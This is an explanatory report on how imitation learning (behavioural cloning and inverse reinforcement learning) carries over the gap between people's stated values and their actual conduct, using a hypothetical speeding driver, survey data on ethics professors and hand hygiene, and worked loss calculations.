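# Stated and Revealed Preferences in Learning from Human Demonstrations

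## What people say, what they do, and how machines learn from demonstrations

Imitation learning is a branch of machine learning in which a program learns a task from records of an expert doing it. The expert is usually a person, such as a driver or crane operator, but can also be older control software. Engineers use imitation learning to train robots and self-driving cars, and language models learn in much the same way from text people wrote.

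People do not always act as they say they do. A driver may argue for the speed limit and break it the same afternoon. A program trained on records of that driving learns the speeding along with the driving skill, but the records don't include the driver's opinion of speeding. Economics, psychology and computer science all bear on how much of this gap between what people say and what they do ends up in the trained machine, and whether any of it should.

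### Stated and revealed preference

A stated preference is what a person says they value or would choose. It is usually a survey answer, but it can also be a promise or a remark to a passenger. A revealed preference is what a person's actual choices suggest they value, given assumptions about how they choose. The textbook chapter *Preferences* adds a third kind, the idealised preference, which a person would hold with perfect information and judgement and which nobody can record directly.

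The idea of inferring preferences from choices comes from the American economist Paul Samuelson. Economists of the 1870s had explained buying by utility, which they understood as a feeling of pleasure in the buyer. By the 1930s that psychology had fallen into disrepute, and economists were turning to bare rankings of better and worse. In *A Note on the Pure Theory of Consumer's Behaviour* (1938), Samuelson thought this change did not go far enough. Without its psychology, utility could explain behaviour only in a circle, and the rankings still showed "vestigial traces of the utility concept". He proposed starting from purchases instead. Suppose a shopper spends £10 on basket x when basket y would have cost £9. The shopper could have bought y but chose x, and so has revealed a preference for x over y, as Demuynck and Hjertstrand define it in *Samuelson's Approach to Revealed Preference Theory*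 (2019). The weak axiom of revealed preference requires that the same shopper not reveal a preference for y over x on some other day. In 1948 Samuelson called the consumer a "guinea-pig" who "by his market behaviour, reveals his preference pattern", provided that a consistent pattern exists.

Revealed preference theory was originally meant to remove mental states from consumer theory, according to the historian of economics D. Wade Hands in *The Road to Rationalization*. Engineers, by contrast, study behaviour to infer the values behind it. Yet even Samuelson wanted more than a description of shopping. As Econlib's *Paul Anthony Samuelson* explains, he aimed to tell from a consumer's choices whether a change in prices had left that person better off, which is already a judgement about someone's good. Later theorists extended the theory beyond shopping. In the abstract framework that the encyclopedia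 entry *Revealed Preference* describes, a person chooses from any set of alternatives, with no prices involved, so it applies to a driver settling on a speed as well as to a shopper.

### Why engineers use demonstrations

A demonstration records a person performing a task as pairs of situations and actions. In driving, the situation might be the camera images and speed at one moment, and the action what the driver did with the wheel and pedals. In *Imitation Learning in the Deep Learning Era*, Chrysomallis and Chalkiadakis (2025) use "demonstration" only for records that include the actions. They use "observations" for records that contain only the sequence of situations, such as a video filmed from the pavement, from which the learner has to infer the actions.

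A policy is a rule, possibly random, that gives an action for each situation. The trained machine's policy is stored as numbers. The driver also has a policy, in the sense that some regularity produces the driving, whether or not the driver could put it into words. Imitation learning tries to bring the machine's policy close to the expert's.

Learning a task indirectly, through an expert, makes sense because people can often show what they cannot specify. A favourite example in the 1990s was the container crane, which swings heavy loads from dock to ship on a rope. Sammut reported in 1996 that traditional control theory could not supply the best way to run one. Some human operators did far better than others, and better than the automated systems, yet could not say how. Bratko (1997), in *Qualitative Reconstruction of Control Skill*, made the same observation about complex control tasks in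 general and described the remedy then in use, a program that reconstructs the skill from traces of the operator's behaviour. The technique was already called "behavioural cloning", a name that Urbančič and Bratko (1995), in *Vedenjsko kloniranje z metodami strojnega učenja*, credit to Donald Michie, a British pioneer of artificial intelligence.

Sammut added, however, that crane operators usually know the goals and sub-goals their technique serves, even though the technique itself is hidden from them. What skilled people say may therefore be a fair guide to their goals but a poor guide to how they achieve them. A demonstration contains both the goals and the technique, mixed together.

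Most drivers could list what they care about on the road, such as a short journey, a smooth ride and no collisions, but they could not say how many seconds of delay they would accept to avoid braking hard once. A machine that plans by optimisation needs that figure because it works from a reward function, a numerical score for outcomes or actions that stands for what an agent wants (or what an engineer takes it to want). Abbeel and Ng, in *Apprenticeship Learning via Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2004), chose driving as their example of a task where it is hard to write down how the aims trade off. *Apprenticeship Learning for Motion Planning with Application to Parking Lot Navigation*, a paper about a robotic car, responds to a similar problem. Good results normally required careful tuning of the cost terms by hand, and demonstrating a few good trajectories was often much easier.

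Safety and speed are also reasons to learn from demonstrations. Gammelli, Lorenzetti and colleagues (2026), in *Principles of Robot Autonomy*, note that a machine can exploit a badly designed reward function in ways its designers didn't want, and that letting a robot learn by trial and error near people can be dangerous. Trial and error is also slow, often taking thousands or millions of steps. Learning from recorded driving avoids much of the trouble.

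Engineers turn such records into a policy in two main ways. Behavioural cloning uses supervised learning to train a policy to predict the demonstrator's action in each situation, minimising the difference between its predictions and the recorded actions. Inverse reinforcement learning, or IRL, infers a reward function that would explain the demonstrations, usually to optimise it afterwards. Chrysomallis and Chalkiadakis describe this as the difference between learning how an expert acts and learning why.

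Gammelli and colleagues illustrate the difference between cloning and IRL with a robot that must learn to cross a city quickly from an expert's routes. Cloning might teach the robot to turn right at a certain junction, which is of little use at junctions the expert never visited. IRL might infer that the expert prefers roads with higher speed limits and fewer stop signs, a preference the robot can apply anywhere in the city. The robot then takes roads the expert never took, based on reasons that were only inferred from the expert's routes.

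In their basic forms neither method has any input for what the expert said. The demonstrations are the whole of the evidence.

### A driver on a 50 km/h road

A hypothetical driver says "I keep to the limit" and commutes along a clear, straight stretch of road with a limit of 50 km/h. A device in the car records the speed there on every drive. In this made-up data, the driver goes 50 km/h on 20% of drives, 55 km/h on 50% and 60 km/h on 30%. To keep the arithmetic simple, we assume the situation is identical each time, so the demonstrations differ only in the action.

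The driver's stated preference is to drive at no more than 50 km/h. The driver goes faster in 80% of drives, so 80% of the demonstrations contradict the statement if it is taken literally. If "the limit" is taken more loosely to mean the limit give or take 5 km/h, only the 30% of drives at 60 contradict it.

In the log, the driver does 50 on Monday when 60 was possible, and 60 on Tuesday when 50 was possible. On a strict reading, each speed is revealed preferred to the other, which Samuelson's condition rules out. The driver may not care which speed they drive at, the days may have differed in some way that the log doesn't record, such as a late start, or people may pick speeds partly by chance. Each explanation gives a different account of what the driver values, and the log alone is not enough to tell which is right. This is why the definition of revealed preference includes the words "given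 assumptions about how they choose". In IRL, such an assumption is the demonstrator model, which describes how a person's values turn into actions, including mistakes and habits.

Now suppose that an engineer trains a policy on the log and lets it drive the same road. A single number can express how much of the contradiction has come through. Call it carry-over, which is not a standard term in the field:

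carry-over = (share of the learned policy's acts that go against the demonstrators' stated value) ÷ (the same share among the demonstrators)

The denominator for this driver is 80%. The table gives the carry-over for some policies that training might produce.

| Learned policy on the 50 km/h road | Share of drives over 50 | Carry-over |
|---|---|---|
| 50 km/h on every drive | 0% | 0 |
| 50 km/h on 60% of drives, 55 on the rest | 40% | 0.5 |
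| The driver's own mix of 50, 55 and 60 | 80% | 1 |
| 55 km/h on every drive | 100% | 1.25 |

A carry-over of 1 means the machine goes against what the driver said exactly as often as the driver does. The policy in the last row, which always picks the driver's most common speed, never reaches 60 km/h and averages slightly less than the driver's 55.5 km/h, yet it breaks the limit more often than the driver did.

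The measure counts breaches but ignores their size, so a policy that drove at 90 km/h on 80% of drives would also score 1. Both shares must come from the same kind of road, or the ratio will reflect differences in traffic conditions instead of policies. If the demonstrators always do what they say, the denominator is zero and carry-over cannot be calculated.

### Three questions that people run together

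Suppose the trained car breaks the speed limit on 80% of drives. This is evidence about what the car has learned, but not about what the driver really wants or what a good assistant should do.

An engineer can measure whether the method reproduces the driver's conduct by comparing the car's speeds with the driver's. Carry-over is one way to make this comparison. The speeds can clearly match regardless of what was going on in the driver's mind.

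Testing the car cannot show whether the driver's conduct reflects what the driver values. The driver may sincerely want to keep to 50 but drift upwards when someone follows too closely, or may want to be at work early and talk about the limit because it sounds responsible. The log could be the same in both cases, and then a clone trained on it would be the same too.

Whether a learner should copy a driver's conduct depends partly on other people. A driver may sincerely like going 60 km/h on this road, but the law and the interests of pedestrians also matter. Conduct can also be worth copying even if it does not express a value. A driver might slow down before every blind bend purely out of habit, because an instructor drilled it in decades ago, and a car would do well to learn that habit.

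The technical literature often assumes that a faithful copy of an expert's behaviour is also a desirable one. Gammelli and colleagues say that imitation learning takes the expert's behaviour to be optimal, or at least good, and therefore does not need a predefined reward function. That assumption is reasonable for a crane operator chosen because the loads arrive quickly, but when a commuter responds to a speed limit, whether the behaviour is good is the question in dispute.

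Abbeel and Ng make a more careful claim. They treat the expert as trying to maximise an unknown reward function, a weighted sum of known features, and show that their learned policy will perform nearly as well as the expert, as measured by that function, even if the algorithm never recovers it. This is a strong guarantee about performance, but it is not evidence of what the driver values, because Abbeel and Ng assume that the driver is pursuing those values on the road.

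The word "suboptimal" can hide the same difficulty. Chrysomallis and Chalkiadakis warn that suboptimal experts may introduce errors into the data, which the learner then repeats, and they point to methods that correct for this by reducing the expert's influence. But someone has to decide which aim counts before any method can correct the data. Driving at 60 km/h on a clear road is good if the aim is to reach the office early, but under the aim the driver stated, the 60 km/h records (30% of the data) and the 55 km/h records (another 50%) are all errors.

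Because the three questions call for different evidence, the next section starts with people and why experts act against the values they state. Two mathematical sections then cover what behavioural cloning copies and what inverse reinforcement learning infers, and both calculate the carry-over for the driver above. The section after those covers the problem of telling values apart from mistakes and habits when conduct is the only evidence. Status-seeking has its own section because people do it for an audience, and others tend to copy those whom the audience respects. The report then covers the evidence from machines, first cars trained on human driving and then language models. The last two sections cover how to use statements alongside demonstrations, including which to trust when they conflict, and what the evidence as a whole supports.

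## Why experts act against the values they state

The driver who says "I keep to the limit" may usually exceed it for any of several reasons. The table lists six causes of such a gap between what people say and what they do, each with a driving example and what someone who records only the behavior would learn.

| Cause | Example | What ends up in the recording |
|---|---|---|
| Skill the expert cannot put into words | A driver says "I brake for the bend" but really eases off well before it | The real technique, which the driver's own account leaves out |
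| Weakness of will | A driver resolves to do 50, then speeds up when someone follows closely | Lapses that look just like deliberate choices |
| Wrong beliefs about one's own conduct | A driver who rarely checks the speedometer sincerely believes the car is doing 50 | The true speeds, which would surprise the driver |
| Social desirability | A driver who enjoys doing 60 tells a survey otherwise | The speed the driver likes, whatever the survey answer |
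| Constraints such as time and pay | A courier who earns by the parcel speeds to finish the round | A response to the pay scheme that looks like a taste for speed |
| Values that hold in one role but not another | A parent keeps to 50 with children in the car and does 60 alone | Conduct from whichever role the recorder happened to catch |

Wrong beliefs and social desirability make a driver's statement inaccurate but don't change how they drive. Weakness of will does change how they drive, because a weak-willed driver speeds despite judging that it would be better not to. The courier may not disapprove of speeding, since it may be the best option given the pay. Unspoken skill mostly makes the statement incomplete, as with Sammut's crane operators, who knew their goals but could not describe their technique.

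"I keep to the limit" is also ambiguous. It can mean that drivers should keep to 50, which is a norm, or that the speaker usually does, which is a habit. A driver can sincerely believe in the norm and still misjudge how fast he usually drives. Many studies of the gap between what people say and what they do ask only about habits, so they are weaker evidence about values than they appear.

### Ethics professors

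Ethics professors offer a test of whether thinking hard about values narrows the gap between the values people state and how they act. Schwitzgebel and Rust (2011), in *The Self-Reported Moral Behavior of Ethics Professors*, sent a questionnaire to 980 professors in five US states. Replies came from 198 ethicists, 208 other philosophers and 167 professors in other departments. Respondents rated actions on a nine-point scale from "very morally bad" to "very morally good", then reported their own behavior. On a few issues the researchers also had direct records of conduct, so they could compare respondents' moral judgments, self-reports and actual behavior.

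The groups differed most over meat. Regularly eating the meat of mammals was morally bad according to 60% of the ethicists, 45% of the other philosophers and 19% of the other professors. Yet 37% of the ethicists said they had eaten such meat at their last evening meal, against 33% and 45% in the other groups. The norm did count for something. Among ethicists who condemned eating meat, 27% had eaten it the evening before, compared with 52% of those who did not condemn it. (Strictly, one dinner does not contradict a view about eating meat regularly.)

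Ethicists also had the most demanding views on charity. Those who thought a typical professor should give recommended 5.9% of income on average. The ethicists who had given in the previous year reported giving 3.7%, about the same as professors outside philosophy.

Schwitzgebel and Rust tested directly whether professors answered student e-mail. In all three groups, at least 83% of professors rated it as bad not to answer students consistently, and about half said that they answered every message. The researchers had sent them up to three e-mails that looked as if they came from students, with questions about matters such as office hours. Of the 122 professors who claimed a perfect record and had received all three messages, only 31% had answered all three. Professors who rated neglecting e-mail as bad replied to 63% of the messages, and the rest replied to 61%. Some respondents later explained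 that they had taken "student" to mean someone whose name they recognised, which would excuse some of the missing replies.

There was almost no gap between reported and actual voting. Of the respondents eligible to vote in the United States, 98% said they had voted in the 2008 presidential election, and about 96% had, according to state records. Among the 88 people with complete records since 2000, the average respondent had voted in 10.6 elections but claimed only 9.2. People may report voting in a presidential election much more accurately than answering e-mail because voting is a single, memorable act, while answering e-mail is a habit made up of hundreds of small ones. But memory can't fully explain the misreporting, because about four in ten of the philosophers missing from the American Philosophical Association's membership list said they were paying members, which is an easy thing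 to know about oneself.

Even when people's behavior closely matches their stated values, the values may not have caused the behavior. The three groups voted equally often, but the ethicists' ratings of voting correlated most strongly with their own voting records, at 0.36 compared with 0.14 for other philosophers and 0.01 for the third group. According to Schwitzgebel and Rust, the simplest explanation is that the ethicists had adjusted their opinions to fit what they already did. In the same way, a driver who slows down to save fuel might come to believe in the speed limit.

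Across all the issues, the link between attitude and behaviour was weak in every group, with combined correlations between 0.16 and 0.24 on the nine-point scale. Overall, ethicists were no more consistent than their colleagues. They also behaved no better, averaging 4.4 out of 7 on a tally of good conduct, against 4.3 for the other philosophers and 4.5 for the rest.

Two later teams repeated the survey elsewhere. A replication in German-speaking countries, described by Hou, Ding and Yu (2022) in *The moral behavior of ethics professors*, again found that ethicists behaved no better on average, except that they held stricter views on meat and reported eating less of it. Hou, Ding and Yu's own survey in mainland China drew 368 replies from 4,482 professors. They found no significant difference between ethicists and others on most issues, but ethicists held stricter views on meat and membership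 fees, and these views matched the behaviour they reported.

Only 8% of the professors contacted for the Chinese study responded, so the sample may be unusual, and the study relied on their own reports of their behaviour. It is therefore better evidence for the finding about ethicists than for any estimate of the gap between what professors say and what they do. Hou and colleagues point out, with some justification, that the low response rate is itself a kind of direct evidence of how professors treat their e-mail.

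### Clean hands

Hospital hygiene has the advantage of a clear standard. The World Health Organization names five occasions when staff should clean their hands, including before touching a patient and after exposure to body fluids, and an observer on the ward can count how often they do.

Kulkarni, Greene and colleagues (2026), in *Comparing observed with self-reported hand hygiene adherence among bedside nurses and physicians*, watched staff enter and leave patients' rooms at two US hospitals. Nurses cleaned their hands on 46% of occasions and physicians on 83%. The nurses estimated their own compliance at 95% and the physicians at 91%. The two groups gave almost the same estimates despite behaving very differently, so they probably based their answers more on the rule than on memory of what they had done.

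Gaps elsewhere range from very large to negligible. Lamping, Tomsic and colleagues (2022), in *Do task and item difficulty affect overestimation of one’s hand hygiene compliance?*, surveyed 318 physicians and nurses in six German hospitals and compared their answers with observations from the same hospitals. They also cite a Thai study that found a far larger gap and a study of three other German hospitals that found hardly any. *Adherence to basic hygiene routines in an infectious disease setting* uses a score that covers more than hand cleaning.

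| Staff | Observed | Self-reported | Gap in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Thai study cited by Lamping and colleagues | 23% | 82% | 59 |
| US nurses, Kulkarni and colleagues | 46% | 95% | 49 |
| German physicians, Lamping and colleagues | 59% | 87% | 28 |
| German nurses, Lamping and colleagues | 66% | 84% | 19 |
| Staff in *Adherence to basic hygiene routines in an infectious disease setting* | 76% | 92% | 16 |
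| US physicians, Kulkarni and colleagues | 83% | 91% | 8 |
| Three German hospitals cited by Lamping and colleagues | 75% | 77% | 2 |

The self-reports all lie between 77% and 95%, while the observed rates range from 23% to 83%, so most of the variation in the gap comes from differences in what people do.

Vanity may explain the inflated answers, but Lamping and colleagues offer another explanation. People who do not know their own rate on a task tend to guess something near an overall average, which is too high for tasks they do badly. In their data, physicians overestimated most for disinfecting their hands before a sterile procedure, such as changing a dressing. They said they did so 93% of the time, but observers counted 32%. Across the five occasions, overestimation rose steeply as observed compliance fell, with a correlation of −0.88. Part of that correlation is arithmetic, because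 a lower true rate leaves more room to overestimate. When the researchers divided each overestimate by the largest one possible, the correlation weakened to −0.63 and was no longer statistically significant. Physicians' ignorance of their own rates may well contribute to the overestimates, but the data don't show how much.

Staff also hold wrong beliefs about how they compare with each other. *Overestimation of Personal Hand Hygiene Performance and Barriers to Hand Hygiene* (Srikanth, Ching and colleagues, 2025) surveyed 100 staff in four intensive care units, and 87% ranked their own hand hygiene in the top quarter. Drivers misjudge their own style too, which matters when engineers ask people how a car should drive.

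These studies mostly compare behavior with reports of behavior. A better design for studying values appears in Healthcare Facilities Today's *Healthcare workers report hand hygiene compliance*, which describes research in which staff first wrote down what they thought they ought to do and then logged what they did over three two-hour periods. Only 20% of physicians and 28% of nurses always met their own standard, compared with 66% of physiotherapists. The test was demanding, since one missed occasion was enough to fail it, but the staff had set the standard themselves.

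Researchers have not settled whether healthcare staff who care more about hand hygiene also clean their hands more. Jenner, Fletcher and colleagues (2006), in *Discrepancy between self-reported and observed hand hygiene behaviour in healthcare professionals*, watched 71 people for 132 hours and found that their hand hygiene was unrelated to either their intentions or their self-reports. van Dijk, Nieboer and colleagues (2023), in *Validity of self-reported compliance and behavioural determinants of observed compliance*, studied nine Dutch hospitals and also found no agreement between self-reported and observed rates, but staff motivation, as measured by questionnaire, was associated with better observed compliance. If that result holds up, asking people what motivates them can be informative even when their reports of their own behaviour are nearly worthless.

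### How far constraints explain the gap

Nurses often mention pressure of work as a reason for missing hand hygiene. *Compliance with hand hygiene practices among nursing staff in secondary healthcare hospitals* (Al-Anazi, Al-Dhefeery and colleagues, 2022) reports a survey of 765 nurses in Kuwait. In it, 60% agreed that emergencies and other priorities sometimes made hand hygiene harder, about a fifth admitted that they sometimes forgot, and 85% said they felt guilty when they left it out. Guilt fits weakness of will or forgetting better than indifference, though some nurses may have reported it because it is the respectable answer.

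Where researchers have measured a constraint, its effect looks modest. *High Bed Occupancy Rates in Internal Medicine Departments* covers 12,736 occasions for hand cleaning, and a 10% rise in bed occupancy was associated with only a 1.3% fall in compliance. In the intensive care units that Srikanth and colleagues surveyed, 77% of staff blamed empty dispensers. When the researchers checked, 25 of 113 dispensers were empty, but 24 of those had a full one within eight feet. Pay per parcel may affect couriers more than a full ward affects nurses, so these figures shouldn't be assumed to apply to couriers.

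### Faults in the measurements

A gap can look larger than it is when the people who answer the survey are not the people under observation. Lamping and colleagues could not match questionnaires to the staff they observed, and only about 30% of staff returned one. If more conscientious staff were more likely to reply, even honest answers would exceed the ward average. The observers also watched staff only during ward rounds, while the questions covered the whole working day.

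Comparisons of self-reported and observed behaviour can also mislead when the two are measured on different scales. Al-Anazi and colleagues report that hand-cleaning compliance was 25% by observation and 69.5% by self-report, but the first figure is a share of occasions and the second is the share of nurses who said they always cleaned their hands in four situations. This mismatch probably doesn't exaggerate the gap. Nurses who answered "often" counted as non-compliant, so the nurses were probably claiming to clean their hands on more than 69.5% of occasions. Lamping and colleagues criticise several earlier studies for similar comparisons, in which the error could go either way.

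An observer's presence can hide part of the gap, because people tend to behave better when they know someone is watching. Rahe, Exner and Kruse (2026) tested this in *Validity of hand antisepsis adherence observations*, using dispensers that recorded every use over Wi-Fi in a German intensive care unit. They found that hand cleaning changed during open observation. In Kuwait, the observers were medical students, whose presence on the wards was routine, and only the head nurses knew what they were counting. A driver who knows the car is recording may also drive more carefully than usual, and the log will then show a smaller gap between what the driver says and what the driver normally does.

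### Imagined money and imagined harm

Economists call one version of this gap hypothetical bias, the difference between what people say they would pay for something and what they pay when the money is real. In *Accurately measuring willingness to pay for consumer goods*, Schmidt and Bijmolt (2020) combined 115 comparisons from 77 studies and found that the amounts people said they would pay were on average 21% higher than the amounts they paid with real money.

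Other reviews found a much larger bias. Kanya et al. (2019) reviewed 159 comparisons from 50 papers and found that hypothetical payments were on average 3.2 times the actual ones. The ratios ranged from 0.7, where actual payments exceeded hypothetical ones, to 11.8. The choice of goods may partly explain why the reviews disagree, since shoppers are used to pricing ordinary products. A few extreme ratios can also greatly raise an average.

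How researchers ask a question matters a great deal. Quality Assurance Magazine's *Consumer spending surveys may not tell real story* describes a meta-analysis by the economists Penn and Hu, in which hypothetical bias shrank by 95% when researchers stressed that honest answers were important and valuable. If so, much of the bias comes from people answering carelessly when nothing depends on the answer, and a careful interviewer can remove most of it. That is encouraging for anyone who hopes to correct a machine using people's statements. Careful interviewing helps less with habits such as speeding, because a driver can answer carefully and still be wrong.

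People's stated moral choices also differ from their actual ones, and the stated choice isn't always the more flattering one. In *Of Mice, Men, and Trolleys* (2018), Bostyn and colleagues put people in front of two cages, one holding five mice and the other a single mouse. The five would get an electric shock unless the participant pressed a button to send it to the single mouse instead. No mouse was in danger, but the participants didn't know that. Among those facing the real cages, 16% didn't press the button, while 34% of people who only read about the situation said they wouldn't press it.

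Neither answer is clearly more respectable, so a wish for approval doesn't explain the difference well. Participants' answers to other imaginary dilemmas also didn't predict who would press the button, although they did predict to some extent how people thought and felt about the decision. What someone says about an imagined case may sincerely reflect their moral outlook without being a good predictor of what they will do.

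### When to believe the conduct and when the statement

Conduct is the better guide where the driver's words leave something out or dress it up. With unspoken skill, the recording holds the trade-offs that the driver makes but can't describe. With social desirability, the driver who likes 60 km/h and denies it has given an answer that is mostly about what other people approve of. (Some conduct is also a performance for other people, and then the recording has the same fault.)

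What a weak-willed driver says is a better guide to their values than how they drive, at least if "values" means what the driver endorses on reflection. Someone who resolves every morning to keep to 50 and regrets speeding every evening is not well described as preferring 60. An economist might reply that regret requires no sacrifice and that the driver chose freely to speed. That reply has some force if the driver never tries to change the habit, but much less if the driver pays for a speed limiter.

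When experts act under a constraint, their stated preference is also the better guide, though for a different reason. The courier's speeding shows what the courier prefers when paid by the parcel. It is good evidence of how that courier will drive next week, but poor evidence of how the courier would drive on a fixed wage. A self-driving van isn't paid by the parcel, so if it copies the speeding, it copies a response to an incentive that doesn't apply to it.

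A driver who is wrong about their own speed may say "I keep to the limit" and sincerely mean it as an aim, even though the log shows that it is false as a report. One way to test whether the aim is sincere is to show the driver the log. If the driver is dismayed and slows down, the aim was sincere. If the driver shrugs and carries on at 55, their conduct was the better guide to what they value.

When a person holds a value only in a particular role, whether to learn from their statements or their behaviour depends on the job the machine will do. Suppose a parent says "I keep to the limit", which is true of trips with the children, but speeds at 60 when alone. The statement and the recorded driving are both accurate evidence, but about different trips. An engineer building a self-driving school bus should prefer the statement, even if most of the recorded kilometres contradict it.

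## What behavioural cloning copies

In behavioural cloning, the engineer adjusts a policy, usually a neural network, until it gives high probability to the recorded actions. The log contains only the actions the expert took, without the alternatives the expert might have chosen. Chrysomallis and Chalkiadakis illustrate this with a car at a crossroads. The learner receives the entry "turn right", even if the driver would have turned left one time in five. It can estimate those odds only from how often each turn appears across many records.

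### The loss and the policy that minimises it

The usual training loss is the cross-entropy, also called the log loss. Write π(a|s) for the probability that the policy gives to action a in situation s. Then

loss = average over all records of log(1 / π(a|s))

A recorded action adds nothing to the loss if the policy gave it a probability of 1, 0.69 if the probability was 0.5, and 4.6 if it was 0.01, using natural logarithms. Foster, Block and Misra (2024) explain in *Is Behavior Cloning All You Need?* that minimising this loss is a form of maximum likelihood estimation, which picks the policy that makes the whole log of demonstrations most probable.

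On the 50 km/h road every situation is the same, so the policy consists of three probabilities, q50, q55 and q60, which sum to 1. With the driver's frequencies of 20%, 50% and 30%, the loss is

0.2 log(1/q50) + 0.5 log(1/q55) + 0.3 log(1/q60)

Suppose the engineer moves a little probability from 50 to 55. The middle term of the loss falls at a rate of 0.5/q55, and the first term rises at a rate of 0.2/q50. At the minimum, no such move between speeds lowers the loss, so 0.2/q50, 0.5/q55 and 0.3/q60 must be equal. Because the probabilities and the frequencies both sum to 1, each probability must then equal its frequency, so the clone with the lowest loss speeds exactly as often as the driver does.

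| Policy (chance of 50, 55 and 60 km/h) | Loss |
|---|---|
| 20%, 50%, 30% (the driver's own mix) | 1.03 |
| One third each | 1.10 |
| 60%, 30%, 10% | 1.39 |
| 98%, 1%, 1% | 3.69 |
| 100%, 0%, 0% (what the driver says) | Infinite |

The policy that does what the driver says gets the worst possible score, because it treats 80% of the log as impossible.

The same argument applies separately to each situation when there are many. The minimiser is the demonstrators' own distribution of actions, given what the log records about the situation. Real training only approaches it. Foster and colleagues consider a finite set of N candidate policies that includes the expert's. They show that after n recorded runs, with probability at least 1 − δ, the squared Hellinger distance (a measure of how far apart two probability distributions are) between the clone's runs and the expert's is at most 2 log(N/δ)/n.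 The bound also holds for experts who act partly at random, like the driver.

With other losses, the clone copies other features of the log. Squared error, common when the action is a number, has its minimum at the average, so the clone would drive at 55.5 km/h every time, a speed the driver never chose. A loss that counts mismatches has its minimum at the most common action, so the clone would always drive at 55 km/h and, like the first clone, break the limit on every drive.

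### Where a statement could enter

The loss doesn't depend on what the driver said, so two drivers with identical logs and opposite opinions produce the same clone. Collecting more drives only brings the clone closer to speeding 80% of the time.

An engineer can add what the person said, u, to the policy's inputs, giving π(a|s,u). The policy that minimises the loss then matches the mix of actions that people who said u took in each situation. Such a clone reproduces how people who say "I keep to the limit" drive, which may be unlike driving at the limit. A clone trained on the ethicists' dinners in Schwitzgebel and Rust's survey, with the diner's opinion of eating meat as an input, would still eat meat 27% of the time when that input was "condemns it". The input is informative, since the other ethicists ate meat about twice as often, but carry-over within the group that condemns it is still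 1. If everyone in the log says the same thing, the clone can learn nothing from the input because it never varies.

Language models train with the same loss on written text, where statements are part of the record, and they need separate treatment.

### Sampling and the likeliest action

A cloned policy can choose actions by sampling them at random according to its probabilities or by always taking the most likely action. For the driver, a clone that samples breaks the limit on 80% of drives, a carry-over of 1. A clone that always takes the most likely action drives at 55 km/h every time, a carry-over of 1.25.

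Always taking the most likely action increases common departures from what people say, but it removes rare ones. Suppose a more careful driver goes 50 on 60% of drives, 55 on 30% and 60 on 10%. This driver breaks the limit on 40% of drives, and so does a clone that samples its actions. A clone that always takes the most likely action goes 50 every time, so it never speeds and its carry-over is 0.

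Engineers can also choose something in between by setting a temperature, T. One standard method raises each action's probability to the power 1/T and rescales the results to sum to 1. A temperature of 1 gives plain sampling, and temperatures near 0 come close to always choosing the most likely action.

| Driver's mix of 50, 55 and 60 km/h | Drives over the limit | Carry-over when sampling | Carry-over at temperature 0.5 | Carry-over with the likeliest action |
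|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20%, 50%, 30% | 80% | 1 | 1.12 | 1.25 |
| 60%, 30%, 10% | 40% | 1 | 0.54 | 0 |
| 40%, 30%, 30% | 60% | 1 | 0.88 | 0 |

The driver in the last row speeds on most drives, but the clone never does, because the driver's speeding is split between two speeds, each less common than 50. If the device had logged only "within the limit" or "over it", the most likely entry would have been "over it", and carry-over would have been 1.67. The outcome can therefore depend on how finely the device divides up speeds.

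Real frequencies can fall on either side of 50%. In Kulkarni and colleagues' hospital observations, nurses cleaned their hands on 46% of occasions and physicians on 83%. If a clone were trained on each group, with no further detail about each occasion, and always chose the likeliest action, the nurses' clone would never clean its hands and the physicians' clone always would. The nurses missed 54% of occasions, so their clone's carry-over would be 1.85, while that of the physicians' clone would be 0.

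Sampling can also go wrong. The driver picks a speed once and holds it for the whole drive. If the clone draws a new speed on each of ten stretches of road, it matches the driver's frequencies on every stretch, but the chance that it stays at 50 throughout is 0.2 to the tenth power, about one in ten million. The clone therefore speeds at some point on practically every drive. Adding the current speed to the recorded situation fixes this, because the clone can then learn that the driver rarely changes speed.

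### Small errors that build up

A clone's predictions are never perfect, and on the road each action changes the next situation. A car that drifts slightly wide reaches a position the expert was rarely in, so the log has few examples of it and the next prediction is likely to be worse. Researchers call this compounding error. In 2010 Ross and Bagnell showed that it can make total error grow with the square of the task's length. If each step has a 0.1% chance of a mistake, and one mistake spoils the rest of the run, a run of 100 steps loses about 5 steps on average, and a run of 200 loses about 19, nearly four times as many. In one remedy, known as DAgger, the clone acts during training and the expert says what they would have done in the situations it reaches.

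Foster and colleagues found that cloning can avoid the quadratic growth. They studied cloning with the log loss when the expert always acts the same way in the same situation and one network handles every step. The number of demonstrations needed then grows at most in proportion to the length of the task, and not at all if the total reward stays on a fixed scale. The older analysis counted mistakes in situations the expert reaches, then added a penalty for moving to situations the clone reaches. Foster and colleagues compared whole runs. Expert and clone pass through the same situations until they first disagree, so the chance that they ever disagree is the same whichever of them is in control, and no penalty is needed. In tests on a simulated walking robot and an Atari game, longer tasks did not widen the gap between clone and expert. When the expert acts partly at random, as the driver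 does, the number of demonstrations needed can still grow with the square of the task's length in the worst case.

These guarantees rely on the clone matching the expert's action exactly most of the time. That is possible for chess moves or words but not for a steering angle, which can take any value in a range. *The Pitfalls of Imitation Learning when Actions are Continuous* (Simchowitz, Pfrommer and Jadbabaie, 2025) proves that errors can then compound exponentially. In the problems it constructs, the error over a run of H steps grows at least in proportion to 1.05 to the power H, up to a ceiling. That factor is about 130 after 100 steps and about 17,000 after 200. The error grows this way even though the expert is smooth and predictable and the physical system damps out disturbances on its own. The learner cannot tell from the demonstrations which of two systems it is controlling, and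 corrections that steady one destabilise the other.

The proof covers any method that learns from demonstrations alone and returns a smooth, simple policy, including inverse reinforcement learning without further practice. More elaborate policies can fall outside it. In simulations, Simchowitz and colleagues found that diffusion policies, which generate actions by a more complex random process, drifted less than plain cloning, and that committing to several actions at a time reduced drift further. They also proved that plain cloning works well when the demonstrations are varied enough. These are worst-case results about specially built systems, so they explain why some robots drift but don't predict how often.

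Once compounding errors have made the car drift away from the situations in the driver's log, it may behave in ways that match neither what the driver said nor what the log shows. An engineer who checks what the car has copied only in recorded situations could miss this.

### Causes missing from the record

Suppose the driver goes 60 only when late for work, which happens on 30% of days, and the log doesn't record lateness. The clone will go 60 on a random 30% of days. It speeds as often as the driver, so carry-over is 1, but most of its fast drives fall on days when the driver would have had no reason to hurry.

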